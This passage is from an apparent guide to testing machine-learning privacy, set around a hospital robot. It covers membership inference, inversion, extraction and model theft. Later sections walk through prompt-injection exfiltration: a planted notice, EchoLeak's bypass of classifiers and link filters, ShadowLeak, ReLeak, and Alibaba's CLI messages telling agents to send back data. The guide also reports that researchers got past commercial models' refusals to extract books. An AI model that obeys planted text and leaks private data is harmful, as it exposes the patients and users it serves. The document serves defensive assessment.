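Carlini and colleagues compared the three attacks on a model that sorts pictures into 100 classes. The last column gives the share of members each attack found when it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of non-members.

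| Attack | Shadow models | Average accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | None | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri's method | 256 | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 256 | 82.6% | 27.6% |

Training one shadow model took six minutes, so training 256 takes about 26 hours on one machine, and the same set can be used to test every record in the dataset. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record and measures how unusual the target model's score would be if the record had not been in its training data. At the same false-positive rate, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's. An urgency model trained on tables of patient data is probably small enough for the full attack.

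### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy, 50.05%. The first identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, so it completely exposes one person in a thousand. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about anyone, which makes it practically useless.

Many studies report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy because it covers every threshold, including those that wrongly flag most non-members. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Researchers have been slow to give up the older measures, and the position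 paper *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* was still arguing against them in November 2026.

Average accuracy can hide a serious privacy leak. Suppose a test flags 100 of 10,000 members and 10 of 10,000 non-members. Its average accuracy is (100 + 9,990) ÷ 20,000, or 50.45%, which is barely better than guessing. Yet 100 of its 110 flags are correct, so a flagged person has about a 91% chance of being a member.

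That 91% applies only when half the candidates are members. If *π* is the share of members among the candidates, the probability that a flag is correct is

*π* × TPR ÷ (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, here 1% and 0.1%.

| Share of candidates who are members | Probability that a flag is correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
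| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

LiRA's ratio of 55 needs the same correction. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, a patient with that ratio has only about a 5% chance of being a member.

Which row of the table applies depends on the attacker. Someone who tests every resident of a city is near the bottom, while a relative who already suspects that a patient attended the clinic is nearer the top. Even a weak flag can do harm. Jebreel and Sánchez note that it may give an attacker targets for further investigation. An employer may also act on a 9% suspicion, in which case most of the people harmed would never have been in the training data.

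### Good training weakens the attack

Earlier tests of LiRA often used models that had overfitted, meaning that they fitted their training data much better than new data. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the attack on better-trained models. On one image task, LiRA identified 10.3% of the training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and combining these measures with a model pre-trained on a large image collection reduced it to 0.5%. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%.

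The attacker also had to choose the threshold using shadow models, since a real attacker doesn't know who is in the target's training data. The threshold was meant to flag almost no non-members. Against the model with only the standard measures, about 91% of flags were correct when 10% of candidates were members, and about 67% were correct when 1% were members.

The study suggests an easily computed warning sign, the average loss on new data divided by the average loss on training data. This ratio was 71 for the original model and below 2 for the improved ones. A high ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe. On another image task, LiRA still found 3.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in a model with a ratio of only 1.5.

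The people flagged at extremely low false-positive rates also varied widely when the researchers retrained the models, so deleting only the patients flagged in a single test would leave others exposed.

### The dispute over language models

The robot's planner is a language model, and the maker might train it further on messages from hospital staff. Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on such models.

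Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. On most kinds of text, the AUC stayed below 0.6. They give two main reasons for the low scores. First, language models usually process each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text has little effect on the model. Second, new texts repeat phrases from old ones, which makes texts in the training data harder to tell apart from texts outside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in the training data.

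Other studies had reported much better results, but many had compared old texts with new ones. One widely used test, WikiMIA, took its members from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and its non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a simple classifier on the words in these pages, without using any language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it found 94.7% of the members, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Similar "blind" methods beat the published attacks on all eight datasets they examined.

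Even a one-month gap can create this problem. Das and colleagues found that research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than those from February to contain either "GPT-4" or a term linked to a March conference deadline. Differences in topic and writing style can cause the same problem. The published attacks may also have detected some real membership, but these datasets can't show whether they did.

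Nearly all of these attacks used little compute, so they may have failed because their methods were weak. To test this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with up to about a billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA. The attack did clearly better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Larger models were not always easier to attack. The highest AUC, 0.699, was for a model with 85 million parameters, while the largest model's was 0.553.

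Repetition raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Developers often repeat a small set of documents many times when they adapt a general model. Near-chance results for general models therefore give the hospital little reassurance about a planner that the maker has trained repeatedly on staff messages.

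### Results from 2026

Two newer benchmarks match members with non-members more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used partly trained models whose developers had published the order of the training data. Texts that a model had already processed were members, and those it had not yet processed were non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups did not differ in date or topic. None of six attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

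*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the openly documented OLMo 2 models and got better results, with a best average AUC of 0.68. The two studies disagree less than they appear to. One of the best attacks averaged only 0.59 on text from the first stage of training but 0.78 on text from the next stage, where curated maths problems were especially easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, so a careless comparison can affect the AUC more than the choice of attack does.

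The best evidence on single documents comes from a randomised experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a training stage of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the training data. The published model, which had trained on the same data except at the replaced positions, served as a baseline for the probability the model would have assigned to each document without the insertions.

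When a document new to the model was inserted once, its likelihood rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, so training on it clearly had an effect. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the main test found only 3.8% of inserted documents. If 0.2% of candidates were members, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be false positives. The test also compared the two models directly, which no real attacker could do. Attacks that used only the target model had an AUC of at most 0.566.

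Some documents were much easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each source, the same test detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site. It detected 6% of research papers that appeared once in training and 79% of those that appeared eight times, though these figures come from small groups.

A collection is also far easier to detect than a single document, because weak evidence accumulates. If three records each have a likelihood ratio of 5, and the evidence from each is independent, the combined ratio is 5³ = 125. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at the 5% significance level. A patient with many admissions may therefore be easier to identify than a patient with one.

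This test also depends on matching members with similar non-members. After training, the model assigned a higher probability even to research papers that the researchers had never inserted, because it had trained on similar papers. When the researchers compared 13 such papers with non-member posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A hospital could make the same mistake by comparing the cancer patients in its training data with orthopaedic patients outside it.

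### What a valid test needs

The maker of the delivery robot could test the urgency model as follows:

1. **Split the patients at random before training.** The maker should remove duplicates from the whole dataset first, since removing them from only one group makes the groups different. All of a patient's records should go into the same group. Using the newest patients as non-members would repeat the WikiMIA mistake.
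2. **Run a blind check.** A simple classifier that has the records but no access to the model should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the split is faulty.
3. **Try the loss threshold, then LiRA.** Both attacks should use the model's full scores, even if hospital staff see only the order of deliveries, because an intruder in the maker's cloud may see more.
4. **Use enough non-members.** At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 non-members produce about ten false flags. Even then, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. A test with 100 non-members can't measure such a low rate at all.
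5. **Choose the threshold on one set of patients and measure the results on another.** Otherwise the threshold will fit the test data too well.
6. **Report the true-positive rate and the probability that a flag is correct.** The second figure needs a realistic share of members. Patients with rare conditions or many admissions need separate results, because an average can hide them.

A maker with data from only 8,000 patients may not be able to keep 10,000, or even 1,000, out of training to serve as non-members. A design used by Jebreel and Sánchez avoids this problem. They trained 256 models, each on a random half of the data, and used each in turn as the target. With 8,000 patients, each model would have 4,000 non-members, giving about a million comparisons with non-members across all 256 models. These comparisons are not independent, because the same patients appear many times, and they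 test the training method rather than the exact model in the robot.

The hospital can't run most of these tests itself because it doesn't have the maker's training records. It can ask the maker for the results, especially those of the blind check, which is easy to leave out.

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove privacy

An attack may fail only because it is weak. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison, the loss threshold found no members in a setting where LiRA found 27.6% of them. Banaei and colleagues knew that training had changed their model, but the attacks without a comparison model barely detected the change. Wang and colleagues didn't run the computationally intensive attack that worked for Hayes and colleagues, so their benchmark shows only that six less intensive attacks failed.

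An attack can also fail because it tests only for the exact text, not for close copies. Duan and colleagues changed a few words in texts from the training data, and the attacks then classified them as non-members with high confidence. Such a result should not reassure a patient whose record was tested with one date changed, since the model would still have trained on almost everything in it.

A model's maker should report the attacks it tried and their results, for example "LiRA with 256 shadow models found 0.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%", instead of calling the model private. Only a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, covered in a later section, limits attacks that nobody has tried yet.

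A successful attack shows that a model treats a record differently because the record was in its training data, but not that the model will reproduce it. In one test by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were in the training data, yet the researchers could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Extraction needs its own test, which the next section describes.

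### Property inference

In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the training data as a whole. Kiribuchi and colleagues list it separately from membership inference. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on logs from computers that handled bitcoin. The classifier could reveal whether those computers had been patched against two well-known processor flaws, which would help someone planning to break into them.

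For the urgency model, the property might be the share of patients with a drug-resistant infection. Learning this share would not identify any patient, but it could damage the hospital's reputation or stigmatise the district it serves. A model can pass every membership test and still reveal the share, because it depends on thousands of records and hardly changes when one is removed.

Shadow models can test for this too. The maker could train 100 models on data in which 5% of patients have the infection and 100 on data in which 20% do, then train a classifier on the outputs of most of these models to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier sorts the remaining models correctly almost every time, an attacker with similar data could probably use the same method to tell which group the real model resembles.

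## Testing whether training data can be reconstructed or extracted

Attackers can use a membership test only to learn about a record they already have. They use other attacks to try to obtain data they don't have. These attacks can produce four different results, which people often confuse.

| What the attacker gets | Usual name | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A typical input for a class | Model inversion | The face that a staff-recognition model links most strongly to one name |
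| One person's missing attribute | Attribute inference | Whether a patient of known age and medication has a drug-resistant infection |
| An exact training record | Training-data extraction or gradient inversion | A nurse's message, word for word |
| A working copy of the model | Model theft or model extraction | A duplicate of the robot's vision model |

The names of these attacks overlap. Kiribuchi and colleagues list attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction as separate attacks, while NIST's taxonomy classifies all three as reconstruction. Smith and Ingram use "model extraction" both for copying a model and for extracting its training data. An assessor who reads that an attack "recovered training data" should check which result the researchers obtained.

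### Working out a patient's genes from a dose

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), although most researchers would now call their attack attribute inference. They studied a model that suggests a starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's background, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows the dose and everything about the patient except one genetic marker.

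The attacker tries each possible value of the marker in the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. Each value gets a score:

score = (likelihood of an error that large) × (how common the value is).

The attacker then picks the value with the highest score. Suppose 70% of patients have the common form of a gene, for which the model predicts 35 mg a week, and 30% have a rare form, for which it predicts 21 mg. The patient takes 23 mg, and the model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 mg. The common form scores 0.7 × e^(−(12/7)²/2) ≈ 0.16 and the rare form 0.3 × e^(−(2/7)²/2) ≈ 0.29. The probability that the patient has the rare form rises from 30% to 0.29 ÷ (0.16 + 0.29), or about 64%.

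The computer scientist Frank McSherry objected in 2016 that this is ordinary statistical inference. The link between the gene and the dose is a medical fact, so the same guess works for patients whose records the model never trained on, and leaving a patient's record out would not have protected them. A fair test therefore has to compare people in the training data with similar people outside it. If the guesses are equally good for both groups, they reflect a pattern in the population.

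In a 2015 follow-up study, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart made this comparison by attacking two decision trees, which are models that sort people with a series of questions. The trees were built from surveys about private behaviour. The 2014 method worked poorly. For example, it wrongly concluded almost 60% of the time that a person had watched pornography in the past year. The downloadable trees also included counts of the survey respondents who had followed each path. An attack that used these counts produced no false positives for people known to be in the training data, but was much less precise for everyone else.

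A population pattern can't explain that difference. Suppose a tree shows that only one married respondent was over 80, and that this person admitted to an affair. Anyone who knows that their married 82-year-old neighbour took part in the survey would then know the neighbour's answer.

### Reconstructing a face from a name

The 2015 study also included an attack on face-recognition models. The attacker knows a person's name and can see how confident the model is that a picture shows that person. The attacker starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise that confidence. The attack took as little as 1.4 seconds for simple models and 10 to 20 minutes for more complex ones.

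Fredrikson and colleagues asked online workers to use the reconstructed picture to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three models, workers chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled workers nearly 95%. Accuracy was lower for the other two models but still well above chance.

The reconstructed picture resembles the person because each class in these models contained photos of only one person, but it is not a training photo. The same attack on the urgency model's "urgent" class would produce a blend of many patients, which might not match any real patient. An assessor should therefore first check whether any class corresponds to a single person, as it would if the robot recognised staff by their faces.

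Larger networks were harder to invert. *The Secret Revealer* (2020) describes earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing and presents a more successful method, which uses a second model trained on public images to keep the reconstruction realistic. This makes the results harder to judge by eye, because a sharp nose or hairline may come from the public images. A tester should check whether the reconstruction resembles the right person more than it resembles other people of similar age and appearance.

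### Recovering records from training updates

Suppose ten hospitals train the urgency model together through federated learning. Each keeps its records on site and sends the maker only an update, which lists how much each of the model's weights should change to reduce the error on that hospital's records. The updates can still expose private data because they depend on the records, and gradient inversion works backwards from an update to reconstruct the records behind it.

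In the simplest case, the attacker can recover a patient's record from the update by division. A neuron in the model's first layer multiplies the inputs *x* by its weights, adds a constant *b* and passes on the result. If *δ* measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the error, the update contains *δx* for the weights and *δ* for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*, the patient's record. For a patient whose age is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, with *δ* = 0.2, the update contains 0.16 and 0.2, and 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8.

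When simple division doesn't work, the attacker can search for a match:

1. Start with a random candidate record.
2. Calculate the update that this candidate would have produced.
3. Measure how far it is from the hospital's real update.
4. Adjust the candidate to reduce the difference, and repeat.

In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han used this method to recover images and text from updates, in some cases almost exactly. It worked for batches of up to eight images.

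Larger batches make the attack harder because each update mixes several records. If a second patient has an age of 0.4 and a *δ* of 0.3, the division gives (0.16 + 0.12) ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.56, which is neither patient's age. But a neuron that responds to only one patient in the batch still reveals that patient's values unmixed. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues recovered a few recognisable images from an update that covered 100 images. A tester should therefore use the hospitals' actual batch sizes and report the best-recovered record as well as the average.

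### Why language models store some text

Most privacy concerns about the robot's planner involve exact text. Training raises the probability that a language model gives to each next token in its training data. The model can learn to predict "please take this to ward 6" from thousands of similar messages. It can't learn a patient's phone number that way, so training can reduce the error on the number only by storing it in the weights, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output what it has memorised.

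A text that appears once in the training data usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce it, but each repetition makes reproduction more likely. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel reported in 2022 that models generated passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with only one. The text most at risk is therefore unusual and repeated, such as a direct phone number at the end of every message a doctor sends.

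Developers can measure memorisation by planting test strings. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added sentences containing random numbers to the training data. After training, they ranked each planted number against all the other numbers that could have been in its place, according to the probability the model gave them. Their measure, called exposure, is

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank).

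A six-digit code has a million possible values. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is about 19.9, and if it ranks 500,000th, its exposure is 1. A code that the model hasn't memorised has a one-in-a-million chance of ranking first. The method can detect memorisation even if the model never outputs the code in normal use.

### What early extraction attacks recovered

In 2021 Carlini and another group of colleagues showed that attackers could extract real text without knowing what to look for. They generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's language model GPT-2, used membership tests to pick the most suspicious ones and checked 1,800 by hand. Of these, 604 contained text from the training data. Some included people's names, and 16 included contact details of private individuals. Some of the extracted text appeared in only one training document. The largest version of GPT-2 had memorised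 web addresses that appeared at least 33 times within one page.

GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. Later chatbots were further trained to answer questions, and they rarely recited training text when researchers gave them the start of a passage, which made them look safer than they were. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues found an unusual kind of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and output training data. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, some containing personal details.

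OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr's team compared the outputs with a large collection of web text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

### Whole books from recent models

Researchers have since recovered much longer texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave the model 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, and repeated this in small steps through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%.

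Most models had memorised little of most books. On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the collection the books came from, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Starting with only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got it to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. A model with a low average can therefore still leak one document, or one patient's messages, in full.

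How much text can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from the same model with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A test with short prompts can miss text that an attacker who has part of a document could recover.

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the models' normal interfaces. They gave each model a book's opening words and then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two models refused at first, but the researchers got past this. The table shows their best runs for the first Harry Potter book, with costs that exclude the initial work to overcome refusals.

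| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table cannot be used to rank them by safety. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, more than enough to contain a patient's medical history.

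Copies and quotations of famous books appear all over the internet, while a nurse's message may appear only once in the planner's training data. These studies show how much text a model can store and reproduce, but not how likely it is to reveal a particular patient's details.

### Why one attempt understates the risk

A common test gives the model the start of a passage, takes the most probable token at each step and checks whether the output matches the rest of the passage exactly. This test can miss a passage that the model often produces. Suppose the model is certain of 49 tokens in a 50-token passage, but for the remaining token it gives the correct one a probability of 45% and a wrong one 55%. The test always picks the wrong token and reports no leak. Yet a chatbot that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would output the full passage 45% of the time.

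The risk grows with repeated attempts, as it does when the robot passes the same sign many times a day. If a passage has a 1% chance of appearing on each independent attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If staff send the planner 5,000 requests that each have a 0.1% chance of triggering a passage, that passage will almost certainly appear at least once.

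Counting only exact matches also understates the risk, because a leaked diagnosis is still exposed if a comma has changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby* in which one model produced the exact text with a probability of 14.3%. Including two versions with tiny differences raised the total to 35.8%.

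Estimating the probability of such near-copies by repeated sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers' method instead follows the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those close enough to the original. The total is a minimum value for the risk, and calculating it takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. On Wikipedia text, the method raised the share of passages they could extract from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 1.42% to 2.57%.

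### How a test can find too much

Tests can also overstate memorisation, because a good language model can guess common phrases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with similar passages from after its training ended. When the model had to reproduce only ten tokens, it did so for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the newer ones. Ordinary guessing could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent leaks. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be in the training data.

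A current dispute shows how much this matters. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes giving three leading models extra training on novels and then asking them to write passages from other books. It reports that the models reproduced 85–90% of a book in the most extreme cases. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this figure is invalid. Cooper co-wrote the extraction studies above that use stricter rules.

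The disputed figure counts matches of only five words, collected from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could sometimes rebuild a phrase from words in the prompt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of model and book, the study reported 20–51% coverage even though no output matched more than 20 words in a row. The study did not repeat the test on books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches came from guessing.

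Cooper's criticism of the percentages is convincing, but it doesn't show that extra training is harmless. The study that reported them also found continuous matches of up to about 460 words, which guessing cannot explain. Earlier work showed that extra training can make a chatbot output text it memorised in previous training. The robot's maker should test the planner after its final training, because training on staff messages could weaken the original developer's safeguards.

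A model can also memorise text that it would practically never output. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, because it gave those passages much higher probabilities than comparable text it had not trained on. But only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. An attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract some of the memorised passages.

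That is reassuring for long passages but less so for short secrets. If a patient's code has six digits, someone who steals the planner's weights can calculate the probability of each of the million possible codes and try the most likely ones first, without waiting for the planner to output the right one.

### Copying the model itself

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or by reconstructing it from its answers. Reconstructing a simple model takes very few queries. A linear model with 30 inputs has 30 weights and one constant, so 31 well-chosen queries give 31 equations, enough to solve for all 31 values if the model returns exact scores. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this approach on commercial services in 2016. For larger models, the attacker usually collects many answers and trains a substitute to imitate them. In 2024 researchers recovered one layer from each of two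 OpenAI language models for less than $20, though this did not give them a working copy of either model.

A stolen vision model also makes attacks on the robot's sensors easier. The visitor with the sticker could calculate a pattern on the robot's own model, whereas the researchers who tested commercial cars had to use a public model and hope that the pattern would transfer.

To test whether an outsider could copy the model by querying it, the assessor can train a substitute using only the answers an outsider could collect. The assessor should record how often the substitute agrees with the original on new pictures, and whether patterns designed using the substitute also fool the real robot. A substitute that agrees only 80% of the time may still be good enough for designing a harmful sticker.

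### A test plan for the planner

Suppose the maker has trained the planner on 200,000 messages from hospital staff. The maker should run this test because it has both the messages and the weights:

1. **Plant test strings before training.** The maker adds invented messages containing random six-digit codes, some once, some four times and some 16 times. Their exposure shows how much repetition it takes for the planner to memorise a code.
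2. **Set aside comparison messages.** The maker tests 1,000 real messages and 1,000 similar ones kept out of training, matched by ward, date and length. With 1,000 comparison messages, the test can't measure a false-positive rate below about 0.1%.
3. **Limit the prompts to what an attacker could know.** This might be the start of a message or a patient's name. A prompt that contains the answer, or a summary of it, proves nothing.
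4. **Define a match in advance.** The table below gives a rule for each kind of information.
5. **Calculate probabilities where possible.** Otherwise, the maker should make at least 300 attempts per message and count near-copies as well as exact ones.
6. **Test the original language model too.** If it produces the same text without having trained on the staff messages, the text is either easy to guess or came from somewhere else.

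| Information | What counts as a match | What to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Message or note | At least 50 tokens in a row, with no more than five changed | Standard templates, public leaflets and famous quotations |
| Phone or patient number | Every digit correct, and a much higher probability than for numbers not in the training data | Numbers in the prompt and public hospital numbers |
| Fact about a named patient | The right name with the right fact, more often than for similar patients outside the training data | Facts that follow from the prompt or are true of most such patients |

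The rules differ because the 50-token standard is designed to show that a model has memorised a text, not to measure harm. "The patient in bed 4 has HIV" is far too short to meet the standard but could be a serious privacy breach. For short facts, the comparison with patients outside the training data provides the evidence of memorisation that length provides for longer passages.

Excluding common text requires care. In the study of 200 books, Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced a few famous quotations from one of them, including lines from the Bible, that it had probably learned elsewhere. If a comparison message quotes a notice that also appears in the training data, the planner may reproduce it, which makes guessing look more successful than it is and real extraction harder to detect. The maker should find and remove such overlaps before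 setting the threshold for a match.

The report should give the number of attempts, the cost and the matches in both groups, with separate results for messages that appear more than once. If none of the 1,000 real messages leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 600 of the 200,000 messages. A random sample could also miss the few that matter most, so the maker should test every heavily repeated message that contains personal details.

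## Finding leaks while the system is in use

A planner that passes every extraction test can still leak a patient's details, because a working robot handles data that was not used in training. Nurses put names and medicines in their requests. The planner looks up old delivery notes and stores records of past jobs. The cameras capture faces and whiteboards, and flaws in cloud services have exposed other robots' camera images. The software holds passwords for lifts, doors and the maker's cloud. None of this data is in the model's weights, so it needs separate tests.

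### Three conditions for theft by planted text

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data with planted text:

1. The model reads text that an outsider can write.
2. The model can reach private data.
3. The model can send something out to the attacker.

Suppose a visitor tapes up a notice telling the delivery robot to add a small picture to its next status message and put today's patient names in the picture's web address. The planner's prompt then contains both the text of the notice and the delivery list, which includes the names. Since the planner can't reliably separate instructions from other text, it may follow the notice. When a nurse's tablet displays the message, it automatically requests the picture from the visitor's server, and the request contains the names. The robot still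 delivers the insulin on time, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

The third condition is easy to overlook, because a system that can't send email may still be able to display a picture or a link.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, met all three conditions in 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how researchers at Aim Security could steal internal data by sending an employee a single email. The attack got past a series of defences:

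1. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request to a colleague.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's software loaded pictures only from approved addresses. One approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from anywhere, so it passed the stolen data on to the researchers' server.

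Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

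A related 2025 demonstration, ShadowLeak, used an email to make ChatGPT's research tool send out data from a user's inbox. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or employer. A hospital that monitors only its own network could miss a similar leak from a planner that runs in the cloud.

### Demonstrations in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar flaws. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that a Copilot flaw exposed company files and login codes. The attack required one click, according to *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026). *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot in December, none of which required a click.

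The table shows four demonstrations with known outcomes. The details come from Willison, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* and AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

| Product and month of report | What the attack exposed | Fix |
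|---|---|---|
| Claude, July | A user's name, home city and employer | Anthropic stopped the web tool from following links inside pages it had fetched |
| Grok, August | Users' chats and other personal information | None by 20 August, although xAI had known since June |
| Copilot (CoSnitch), August | Sensitive data | Microsoft patched its servers |
| Copilot (ReLeak), December | Work emails, chats and files | Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November |

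The ReLeak researchers know of no real attacks that used their methods. Such demonstrations show what an attacker could take, but they can't show how many victims there are.

### Real thefts

Criminals have used planted text too. AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta* describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding tool. The attacker put instructions in the title of a problem report, and a bot that sorted the reports carried them out. This let the attacker steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software and release a malicious version.

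Other thieves break into the companies that run the models, so they need no planted text. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how HD Moore and his team at Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique fake secrets, from July to November 2026. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that strangers opened the web addresses and used the cloud credentials in those prompts.

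Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that attackers had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos contacted them. Resellers also read prompts, even when a request was set to "zero data retention", which tells the provider not to store it. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 connections. It said it had notified every customer who might be affected. The fake secrets prove that thieves had access, but they don't show how many real customers' prompts the thieves took.

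In December, Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool returned error messages with instructions for AI agents to send back the user's login name, the computer's internet address and the agent's own instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a measure against suspected abuse and said it would stop sending them. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data.

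### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation without influencing the model or breaking the encryption. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the letters but not the length:

encrypted size = original size + *C*,

where *C* is a constant. If *C* is 100 bytes, messages of 104, 105 and 103 bytes contain pieces of 4, 5 and 3 letters. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from such lengths. It accurately reconstructed 29% of an assistant's replies and identified the topic of 55%.

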